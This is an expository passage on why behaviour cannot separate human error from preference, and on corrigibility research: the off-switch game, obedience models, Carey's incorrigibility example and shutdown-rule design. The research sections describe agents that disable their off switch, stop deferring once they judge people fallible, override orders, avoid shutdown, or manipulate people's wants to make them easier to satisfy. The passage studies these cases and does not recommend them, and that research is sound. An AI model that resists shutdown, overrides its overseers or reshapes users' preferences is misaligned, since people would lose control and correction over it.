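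Some flattery has other causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges instead of human raters. Instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. Across 14 finished models, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points without further training when a description of the user came just before the question.

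To separate flattery from fair agreement, the grader had to judge whether the user was right. The raters' votes don't contain that information. People who value honest agreement and people who enjoy hearing that they are right could vote the same way, so a reward model trained only on which answer won might be unable to distinguish them.

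## Why behaviour alone cannot separate error from preference

Suppose a machine could predict everything the ticket buyer would ever do, including how the buyer would respond to other gambles, higher prices and good advice. Further observation would add nothing, yet the machine might still be unable to determine whether the buyer enjoys the draw or misjudges the odds. A choice depends on both the buyer's wants and the buyer's planner, and the machine can observe only the choice.

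Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from this position. Their machine knows a person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. It has to split the policy into a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy:

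p(R) = π

Any planner and reward function that together produce the person's policy are a possible explanation of the person.

### One policy, many explanations

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the same policy whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

The table applies this to the buyer's choice between buying a ticket and skipping it. All four explanations predict that the buyer will buy.

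| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for skipping | What would help the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | More tickets |
| Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | No tickets |
| Buys whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes any difference |
| Overweights small chances | −1 | 0 | No tickets |

The anti-rational planner, which picks the lower reward, leads to the same advice about tickets as the planner that overweights small chances. But it would also apply to the buyer's other choices, which would mean that the buyer hates every meal they choose to eat and wants to be hit by the cars they avoid. A machine that relied on this model would try to reverse everything the buyer does.

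Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves some doubt about what they want, but observing them in enough different environments can remove much of that doubt. That doesn't work here, because the policy already specifies what the person would do in every situation, so new environments would add no information.

Mindermann and Armstrong also use an earlier result to show how far a machine can fall short. Whatever it does, under some reward function it misses the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Suppose a machine decides for a buyer, and either buying is worth 1 and skipping −1, or the reverse. The wrong choice yields 2 less than the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in both cases, and no other method has a better worst case.

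### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity as AIXI does, by the length of the shortest program, and show in four steps that this measure doesn't favour the sensible explanation.

1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the person, whatever it is.
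2. A short program can apply the planner to the rewards and so produce the policy.
3. Another short program can turn the policy into an empty explanation. For example, it can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. It can also make the policy itself the planner and set every reward to 0.
4. So these empty explanations are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

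A sensible explanation can account for thousands of actions with a few wants and habits. The empty explanations can be about as compact, because their programs can begin by running the sensible one.

Reversing the sign of the rewards creates a similar problem. If a planner p and rewards R explain the policy, so do the rewards −R with a planner that reverses every reward before using it. The second explanation adds only two minus signs to the program, so simplicity gives little reason to think that someone wants to gain money rather than lose it.

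The proof depends on the programming language. A rigged language could encode the sensible explanation as a single 0 and require enormously long code for every other explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as flipping a sign or finding the highest number take little code. Nobody has a precise definition of a reasonable language, but these steps do take little code in ordinary ones.

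They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, mainly because it must record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include thousands of facts like this.

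If those facts took up 1,000 bits, the sensible explanation would start with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight. In the earlier AIXI example, 40 informative choices offset a 40-bit handicap. Here both explanations predict every choice perfectly, so no choice is evidence for one over the other.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. In an appendix to the paper, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not remove the empty explanations. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be about equally complex would exclude the examples above, but Mindermann and Armstrong expect other empty explanations to take their place.

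### Unlimited data and computation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion, without a theorem, in an Alignment Forum post. Christiano describes an "easy" version of the problem, in which a machine has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

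Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the ticket buyer would buy the ticket. To do better than the buyer, a machine needs an error model to identify which parts of the buyer's behaviour to leave out. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". But accuracy can't show which error model is right when several predict the same behaviour.

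Asking what the human brain is really optimising may not help either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they talk about what they want.

This argument matters most for machines meant to outperform people, because a machine that only has to match an expert can copy the expert. Christiano also accepts that reward inference works in narrow domains, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. The successful reward inference experiments described earlier fit this pattern, since most used mazes, kitchens or roads and a short list of possible goals.

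### When the human model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct model of human error doesn't guarantee nearly correct conclusions about what people want. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

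One of their theorems is about what actions lead to. Suppose the ticket buyer wants only money but believes that one ticket in 400 wins. To this buyer, a ticket seems to be worth 50 cents more than it costs:

998 × 1/400 − 2 × 399/400 = 0.50

A machine that assumes the buyer knows the true odds, one in 1,000, could explain the 50 cents by inferring that winning $998 feels like winning $2,498, or that losing $2 feels like losing 50 cents. Skalse and Abate prove that any such mismatch, however small, can leave the inferred rewards at least about 0.5 away from the true ones.

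The same is true when the machine's model of a person's patience is wrong. Suppose someone avoids a detour because they would lose 4 units now and gain nothing later. The person multiplies a reward by 0.95 for each step of delay, but the machine's model uses 0.90. Under that model, the behaviour also fits an immediate loss of 94 followed one step later by a gain of 100, because −94 + 0.90 × 100 = −4. With the person's actual factor, the total is −94 + 0.95 × 100 = +1. An assistant that planned with the inferred rewards and the correct factor would therefore recommend the detour.

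Small errors in measuring behaviour can also matter. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, someone who prefers one of two options by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. A machine whose estimate is off by half a percentage point can therefore infer the wrong preference. Skalse and Abate concede that this isn't very worrying when the person is almost indifferent, but they prove that excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem.

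These are worst cases. A machine with a sensible prior would be unlikely to choose a cost of 94 and a gain of 100 over a simple cost of 4, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that a roughly correct model of someone's bias can be useful in practice, though this isn't guaranteed.

Skalse and Abate also find that a wrong value of β does no harm, whereas Ghosal and colleagues find that a high β can be very harmful. The findings differ because of the amount of data: the framework in Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes what a program would learn from unlimited observations. If someone buys a ticket in 27% of weeks, a machine with β = 1 infers that skipping is better by 1, and a machine with β = 5 infers that it is better by 0.2, so both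 get the order right. After a single purchase, however, the machine with β = 5 would assign far too high a probability to buying being better.

Designers can make their models more accurate by adding findings from psychology or learning the planner from data. But in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that some error will remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

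### Trusting regret and other statements

People regularly work out what others want and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as rational and which wants are plausible.

One such assumption is that people are right when they express regret. The forum post *Normative assumptions* applies it to someone who has the chance to get a sword. If the person avoids the sword and later claims to have wanted it, the person may be anti-rational. Someone whose actions consistently match their stated values is probably rational. Calling this second person anti-rational would require a planner that treats swords and statements differently. That takes a longer program, so simplicity starts to favour the sensible explanation.

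Regret about a lottery ticket is hard to interpret. Of every 1,000 tickets, 999 lose, and a buyer may say "I wish I'd kept the money" after any of them. This could mean that buying was a mistake, or only that losing is disappointing. It would be more informative to ask whether the buyer, knowing the odds, would make the same choice again. But a machine that gave this answer more weight than the complaint after losing would be making a further assumption about which regrets count.

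A second *Normative assumptions* post considers trusting what people say in general, but acknowledges that they sometimes lie or mislead. Even honest people can be unsure. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a choice problem with the same structure as the money managers' bets on the Dow Jones index. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. In other research, question order affected what people said about their values.

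Assumptions about regret and other statements can therefore rule out the anti-rational buyer, but we then have to decide which statements to trust. That may be manageable while people's choices, statements and regrets mostly agree. The post *why we need a theory of human values* warns that in extreme and unprecedented situations they could all conflict with one another.

### Using tasks with known rewards

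Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the person's goals are already known, as Shah and colleagues did with simulated demonstrators.

A researcher could ask the ticket buyer to play a game of chance, first trying to win as many points as possible and then trying to lose as many as possible. If the buyer's choices didn't change, the planner would be ignoring rewards. If the buyer did the opposite of what the researcher asked, the planner would be anti-rational. A buyer who sincerely tried to win but still chose poor long shots would probably be overweighting small chances. The researcher could then estimate how much of the buyer's spending on tickets came from this error and how much from enjoyment.

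This would rule out the empty explanations more convincingly than trusting regret does. But it relies on two assumptions that don't follow from the buyer's behaviour. One is that the buyer wants the points, and isn't choosing long shots to make a dull experiment more exciting. The other is that the buyer plans the same way in the laboratory as in the shop. The choices13k results give some reason to doubt the second, since the tendency to overweight small chances may depend on which gambles people face.

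Researchers can partly check whether a person's planner stays the same across tasks by comparing several tasks with known rewards, but they can't check in this way whether it stays the same when the person moves from assigned goals to their own.

### Looking inside the person

The theorem is about behaviour, so information about how someone thinks might help. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and must call or fold. Her cards beat anything Bob could hold except the last two tens, which he is very unlikely to have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, perhaps because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the tens.

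The two explanations assume opposite rewards but predict the same action. If Alice were a program, her code would show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But someone reading the code would need to know that a variable called "board" really refers to the cards on the table, and a human brain doesn't even have such labels.

Even full knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not be enough to separate error from preference. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until somebody outside presses a switch, and then to keep pressing another. The program fits three interpretations of the switch equally well. The switch could force the agent to act against its wants, like brain surgery, free it to do what it already wanted, like a release from social obligations, or change what it enjoys.

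### What language models have read

Language models start with much more than a preference for short programs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that by imitating human text, these models may learn roughly what people mean by words such as "helpful" and "honest". The same text contains many judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, for example that many smokers would like to quit and hardly anyone wants to lose money. A machine that accepted most of these judgements would give very little weight to the hypothesis that the buyer is anti-rational.

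The theorem doesn't count against this approach, because it concerns a machine whose only guide is simplicity. The approach also partly addresses Christiano's worry about writing down a model of human error, since people have already written a great deal about their errors. This approach is probably the most practical of the replies.

However, a machine that learns people's judgements will also learn their mistakes. GPT-4o, for example, tended to assume, as people do, that others choose rationally. People also disagree with each other. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and psychologists dispute whether many biases are errors. A language model's training data will include both the view that lotteries exploit people who misjudge the odds and the view that a ticket is cheap fun.

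Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more specific assumption, that people make sensible use of their limited capacity to think. A machine that assumed this would treat a choice made after long thought as better evidence of what someone wants than a hasty one. They think this may avoid the theorem, because it does more than favour short programs. But it adds the assumption that people are trying to get what they want, which the anti-rational explanation denies. That assumption is very plausible, but it is still normative.

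### When there is no fixed preference

All these replies assume that the buyer has a settled preference about lottery tickets and that a machine could find it with the right evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. In their account, a person evaluates the options in several ways, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides.

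People sometimes cannot weigh one option against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If so, no reward function describes the person exactly, because a reward function gives each option a number, which ranks one above the other or makes them equal.

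Anger can affect any of the three stages. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game is offered $20 out of $100 and angrily refuses. Anger may have made the offer look more insulting, made the insult matter more relative to the money, or stopped the responder from thinking. Anger also made players worse at Castagnetti and colleagues' guessing game. That was an error by the players' own standards, since they presumably wanted the prize whether they were angry or not.

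The refusal is different, because the responder may judge whether $20 is worth the insult differently when angry than when calm. A machine could trust the calm judgment, but that would be another normative assumption, and not always a good one. Someone who calmly puts up with unfair treatment out of habit may see the unfairness more clearly when angry. Asking people which judgment to trust is unlikely to settle the question easily, because the hot-cold empathy gap makes people in one state poor judges of the other.

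The gambler's thrill is even harder to classify as error or preference. In the earlier calculations, enjoyment and overweighting the chance of winning were rival explanations for buying tickets, but the buyer may enjoy the draw *because* winning feels likely. If the thrill disappeared once the buyer understood the odds, the enjoyment would have been real but based on a mistake. The buyer may also have no fixed idea of what the thrill is worth. Under prospect theory, the value they put on it could depend on whether the shop sold tickets singly or a year's worth at a time. If people construct their preferences as they choose, neither value has to be the true one.

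This also makes it harder to tell when a machine is manipulating someone. A program could show the buyer exciting advertisements and infer from the extra purchases that the buyer loves lottery tickets. Mindermann and Armstrong describe a machine that can change people's behaviour and assigns a small probability to the new behaviour reflecting what they really want. If the new wants are much easier to satisfy, changing people may increase the machine's expected reward.

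Even if the objection is right, some choices are still mistakes. A driver who overlooks ice and hits a parked car has made a mistake on any plausible view of what drivers want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest ways to represent unsettled preferences, such as using a range of utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the draw is worth between 50 cents and $3 to the buyer, depending on the day and how someone asks. After subtracting the average loss of $1, a ticket is worth between −$0.50 and +$2, so a machine would have no grounds for calling the purchase right or wrong. If the range were 10 to 60 cents, the ticket would always be a bad buy, and the machine could call it a mistake without knowing exactly what the buyer wants.

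## Deferring to people who make mistakes

If a machine can't determine whether someone buys a lottery ticket because they enjoy the draw or because they have misread the odds, it could defer to the buyer. But deferring helps only if the buyer's answer is better than the machine's own guess. An agent that accounts for human error therefore has to decide when people's corrections are still useful.

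### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this decision to a game between a robot and a person. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which in the model includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

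Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person, who knows which. Acting earns 1 on average. A person who never errs allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it when it is worth −8, so deferring earns 5. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring earns:

½ × (1 − e) × 10 − ½ × e × 8 = 5 − 9e

This is more than 1 as long as e is below 4/9, or about 0.44. The robot should defer even to a very poor judge, because it is itself so uncertain whether the action is good.

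Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But a robot that is certain what the action is worth has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. As the robot becomes more confident, the error rate it should tolerate falls quickly. The table keeps the payoffs of +10 and −8 and changes only the odds.

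| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting earns | Deferring to a perfect judge earns | Robot defers if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 44% |
| 80% | 6.40 | 8.00 | 17% |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |

A better model of human error can make an agent less willing to defer. Suppose a robot is 80% confident and assumes, as premise 3 says it would, that people are idealised optimisers, so it defers. If it then learns that this person errs 30% of the time, deferring is worth only 5.12 and acting is worth 6.40, so it stops asking. If its 80% is right, the person gains from the change on average, but the off switch had stayed in use only because the robot held a false belief about people.

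Designers could try to preserve that false belief. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, doubts this would work, because an agent that ruled out misleading signals from people would be badly handicapped at tasks such as playing Diplomacy. In Neth's example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 40.5. The assistant stops deferring once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%. An answer can mislead even if the user doesn't reason badly, since the assistant may mishear, or the user may be lying or self-deceived.

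Neth also separates deferring from listening. A robot that can hear the answer and then decide for itself never expects to do worse by asking, provided that asking is free and it updates its beliefs correctly. But it may not follow the answer. In the even-odds example with an error rate of 45%, a veto still leaves a 45% chance that the action is worth 10. The action's expected value is then 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 8 = +0.1, so the robot goes ahead despite the veto.

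Deferring can be worse than acting only if the person vetoes good actions, because when they approve a bad one, the robot does no harm it wouldn't have done alone. In the even-odds example, someone who never approved a bad action could veto almost 80% of the good ones and still be worth asking. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that an agent of this kind shuts down when it should, one of which is that the person never requests shutdown needlessly.

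A single error rate is a simplification. Under noisy rationality, people err less when more is at stake, which favours deferring. For robots whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from deferring over the robot's next-best option:

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate. C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. S is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises as the action's true value rises. The term with C is what the robot would lose if the switch operated at random. The term with S is what the robot gains because the person's answer gives it information about the action's value. If the person is no more likely to approve good actions than bad ones, S is zero and deferring can't benefit the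 robot. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool is close to this case, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler an off switch.

In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Designers might be tempted to exaggerate a robot's uncertainty, since a larger σ² in the formula favours deference, but doing so made the simulated robot less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

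### Obedience when the robot's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot orders over many rounds. The robot doesn't know what the person values, but each order is evidence of those values, and the robot may obey or do something else.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. With anyone else, a robot that has a correct model of the person does better by sometimes disobeying. The more the person errs, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, but it takes longer to develop because bad orders are also poor evidence of what the person wants. In the end, the robot follows an order only when it is the best choice, which the robot would then make without being told.

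These results change when the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features the person cared about, a robot whose model left out some of those features disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still reached the maximum gain in the long run.

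The ticket buyer shows why missing features cause disobedience. Suppose a budgeting assistant assumes that the buyer can care only about money, and the buyer, offered zero, one or two tickets, orders one. Zero is best if the buyer values money, and two is best if the buyer wants to lose it. One ticket is never the single best choice, whatever weight the buyer puts on money, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and overrides it. An assistant that also considered the fun of having a ticket in the draw could make sense of the order.

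Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. Their robot infers the wants that best fit the orders so far, without using a prior. Such a robot is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on inferred wants, and in this setting its choices don't depend on how noisy it assumes the person to be. It should therefore nearly always agree with a first order. The researchers had it obey for ten rounds while checking whether the wants it inferred from each order alone would have led it to obey. If they often would not have, its model was probably missing something, and the robot kept obeying. Robots whose models lacked features did better with this test, and robots with a complete model did no worse. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but "err on the side of obedience" until then.

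However, the simulated people made only random errors. The test checks for orders that the model can't explain, so it could miss a biased person's orders, which may have a plausible but false explanation.

### People who can't rank their options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rebuild the off-switch game so that the robot learns from a list of the person's choices, some of them mistaken. They prove that when people make mistakes, a robot will defer only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of what the person wanted never deferred. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which presents the same result, warns against building AI systems on models that leave uncertainty out.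 If answering the robot takes the person even a little effort, a robot with no uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes, because it expects to learn nothing.

Some apparent errors may arise because the question forces a choice between options the person can't rank. Suppose someone is choosing between a job with better pay and a job with more free time, and neither advantage outweighs the other. If a program requires an answer, the person may pick one job on Monday and the other on Thursday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who weighs such advantages slightly differently each time will look like a noisy chooser to a robot that assumes a single ranking. The robot then underestimates the person's competence and has less reason to defer. The usual training data for chatbots could have this effect, since raters generally have to pick one of two answers.

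The proposed remedy lets people say they can't choose, and has the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning no other option is better overall by every one of those functions. This is a weaker guarantee than in the original game, where deferring was the best option. If deferring is better for the person's income and acting is better for their free time, the theory doesn't determine which the robot should do. Benavoli and colleagues say the robot would then take no action, which is cautious but not much help to someone who has to pick a job.

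### Protecting people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid the question of what a person really wants. Their agent tries to keep people able to reach many different goals, whichever ones they turn out to have. It still needs a human model, one that predicts what people would do if they had a given goal. The model can include their limited reasoning and the social norms they expect others to follow. With the suggested settings, a person's power, measured in bits, is:

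power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Each C is the probability that the person would reach a given one of n possible goals if they tried, reduced a little for any delay. Someone who can reliably get either of two outcomes has 1 bit of power. If the same person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, each C is 0.9 and power falls to about 0.7 bits. The agent therefore has a reason to protect people from their own slips.

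An agent can handle human mistakes by asking people to confirm their commands. Under the formulas, with a 10% error rate and a 1% discount for each step of delay, a single command scores 0.89 for getting the person what they meant. Asking for one confirmation raises the score to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the person has more chances to make a mistake and waits longer. The agent eventually obeys, because people who could never get their orders carried out would have less power.

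Another way is to limit the number of options. For a noisily rational person, the best menu has about exp(β) − 1 items when reaching the goal is worth 1 unit of utility. That is about six items at β = 2 and 19 at β = 3. A longer menu contains more goals but makes each one harder to pick correctly.

This agent might check that the ticket buyer meant to order a ticket, but unlike an agent that infers rewards, it doesn't need to decide whether the buyer should want one.

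In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the agent usually leaves its pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to press it too often, or if they would lose too much power without its help. A more useful agent may therefore be harder to pause. Heitzig and Potham also have the agent favour actions it expects to give people more power, without always choosing the one it rates best, because its model of people or its measure of power may be wrong.

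### Should deference depend on competence?

In all these models, an agent's willingness to accept correction depends on what it believes about the person. The best argument for this is that people differ in competence. An agent that obeyed everyone equally would give the toddler control of the car. The same person can also be a good judge of what they enjoy but a poor judge of long odds, and an agent that knew this could defer only on the first. The robot that is 80% confident and faces a person who errs 30% of the time loses an average of 1.28 per decision if it ignores the person's competence and always defers.

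The argument for fixed deference is that an agent needs an off switch because its beliefs may be wrong, and the same wrong beliefs will distort its estimate of a person's competence. If it judges people by how often they choose what it considers best, anyone who keeps objecting to a faulty agent will look incompetent. Watching them for longer may not help, because behaviour alone can't distinguish someone who chooses well but has unexpected wants from someone who chooses badly but has the expected ones. Neth makes a related point about priors. Once people can send misleading signals, deference in the off-switch game depends on the agent's prior over what humans want. That prior is presumably as hard to get right as the specification of human wants that the game seemed to make unnecessary.

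*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward formula, so it scores the −50 as +54. That robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as it should be under the theory, but it scores the risky action higher either way, so it ignores every order, including one to shut down. The resulting losses average 2.5 over all robots, which is more than the possible gains.

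If the designers instead hard-code the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that tries the risky one. Working robots earn 1, faulty ones earn 0, and the average is 0.9. The person doesn't need to know in advance which robots are faulty, and only one small part of the program has to be right.

Always deferring to a person can be worthwhile even if serious faults are rare. Suppose a fault leads a robot to propose an action that would cause a loss of 1,000, and a person who errs 30% of the time would stop it 70% of the time. Always deferring then prevents an average loss of 700 per faulty decision. With a loss of 1.28 on each ordinary decision, deferring is still better overall if more than about one decision in 550 is faulty.

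A rule that an agent must defer to people is harder to implement than to state. A fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown command fails once the agent's tasks are worth more than the bonus. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obeying the command above all tasks, so that no amount of useful work can outweigh it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also makes deference a separate value ranked above the task, and proves a limit on how often the agent will violate its safety values even if it has learned them imperfectly. However, Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rule. Carey points out that a robot hard-coded to obey can still avoid situations where someone could press the off switch. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown may only make it seek shutdown.

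Fixed rules also rely on assumptions about people. Benavoli and colleagues assume that human error affects judgements about tasks but not the shutdown command, which they consider simple enough for anyone to get right, though the toddler is a counterexample. In the off-switch game, being switched off is also worth 0, but a car that stops dead on a motorway may kill someone.

Designers can deal with both problems in advance by deciding who may use the switch and what the machine does when someone presses it, so the agent doesn't have to judge anyone. A crew can safely turn off an aeroplane's autopilot because a qualified pilot can take over. A car can ignore the toddler because its designers gave the switch only to adults, so it wouldn't matter if the car were wrong about human competence. The argument for fixed deference seems stronger for stop commands of this kind, since a needless stop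 does little harm and a missed one may do a great deal.

The argument is weaker for ordinary orders, where a mistake on either side usually does less harm and a good estimate of competence can help. The assistant that manages the ticket buyer's budget could use such an estimate to decide whether to ask again or mention the yearly price. If the buyer still wants the ticket, the assistant should probably buy it, because it may be wrong about the buyer and the ticket costs only $2.

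## Whether the agent must itself decide as people do

A machine may be able to help people without deciding as they do, just as an assistant can buy someone a lottery ticket without liking lotteries. People who disagree give three reasons: every real machine has limited knowledge and computing power, good decisions depend on emotion, and an agent acting for someone should take risks as that person would.

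### Too little knowledge and time

The AI researcher Pei Wang argues that the standard theory of choice is the wrong starting point for a general intelligence. Wang and Hammer's *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* lists four assumptions behind decision theory and reinforcement learning: the agent has a complete list of possible actions, its beliefs about their results form consistent probabilities, one function scores how good every situation is, and there is enough time and memory to do the calculation.

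An assistant told to sort out someone's finances by Friday may not be given a list of options, and coming up with them is much of the work. The person wants to save more and also to travel, but has no fixed rule for trading one off against the other. The assistant may also not have time to compare every mortgage before Friday. Wang and Hammer conclude that designers shouldn't even treat expected-utility maximisers such as AIXI as ideals to approximate, because deciding with ample resources and deciding without them are different problems.

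Their alternative, a reasoning system called NARS, keeps a record of the evidence for each belief. If w observations bear on a belief and w₊ of them support it, then:

frequency = w₊ / w
confidence = w / (w + 1)

Suppose someone has kept to a budget in three weeks out of four. NARS would give the belief that they keep to it a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If they had kept to it in 75 weeks out of 100, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be 0.99. NARS rates a possible goal in a similar way, by the evidence that achieving it would serve its other goals, and it considers as much of that evidence as time allows. It may therefore answer the same question differently when it has less time, as a person might.

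Wang and Hammer offer NARS as proof that such a design is possible, but that doesn't show that it decides better than a good approximation to expected utility. Libratus won at poker with an approximate calculation, but poker has fixed rules and a score in chips. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that expected utility theory confines AI to "small worlds" like poker, which do not include a person's finances.

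### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell's response to the same problem keeps the idea of maximising but applies it to programs instead of actions. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, as Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains, and at least one of them must do as well as any other. That program is bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define it as:

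l\* = the l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that machine M can run

V(l, M, E) is the average utility of running program l on machine M in the environments E. A chess program that searched until it found the perfect move would score badly on this measure, because it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine that must read each letter's address and sort the letter before the next one arrives. The table uses the run times and qualities from another of their examples and adds a second machine that is twice as fast. Quality is the average reward for acting on a rule's answer.

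| Rule | Quality | Time on the slow machine | Time on the fast machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 1 second |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Careful | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. If letters arrive six seconds apart, the best program uses the medium rule on the slow machine and the careful rule on the fast one. Copying the slow machine's program onto the fast machine would lose 0.2 per letter for no benefit.

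In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) identifies three limits on human intelligence: a short life in which to learn, a fixed amount of computing power, and no way to copy what one brain has learned into another. AI systems need not share any of them. For example, the language model GPT-3 learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about as many words as a person would speak in 5,000 years of nonstop talking.

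The Rubik's cube shows how different limits lead to different methods. The fastest human solvers memorise a few dozen to a few hundred move sequences, work towards subgoals such as finishing one side, and need around 50 moves. A computer can look up the shortest solution in a huge table and never needs more than 20. A machine that can store the table has no reason to use the human method, which is excellent for a brain that can't.

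The same goes for biases. If people overestimate vivid outcomes because they can imagine only a few at a time, a machine that can go through millions doesn't need that bias. It can value the $2 lottery ticket with one multiplication. It will still need shortcuts for harder problems, and these will cause errors, but probably not the same ones people make.

Copying people makes more sense where the machine shares their limits. Griffiths gives the example of software that must adapt to a new user, who may abandon it if it learns too slowly. Like a person, the software has little information about someone new, so it would need something like the human ability to learn from a few examples. Even then, it needs good assumptions about people more than it needs to copy their faults.

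### Emotion and the gambling task

In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that people can't decide well without emotion. He had studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes. Many of them still did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous choices about work, money and relationships.

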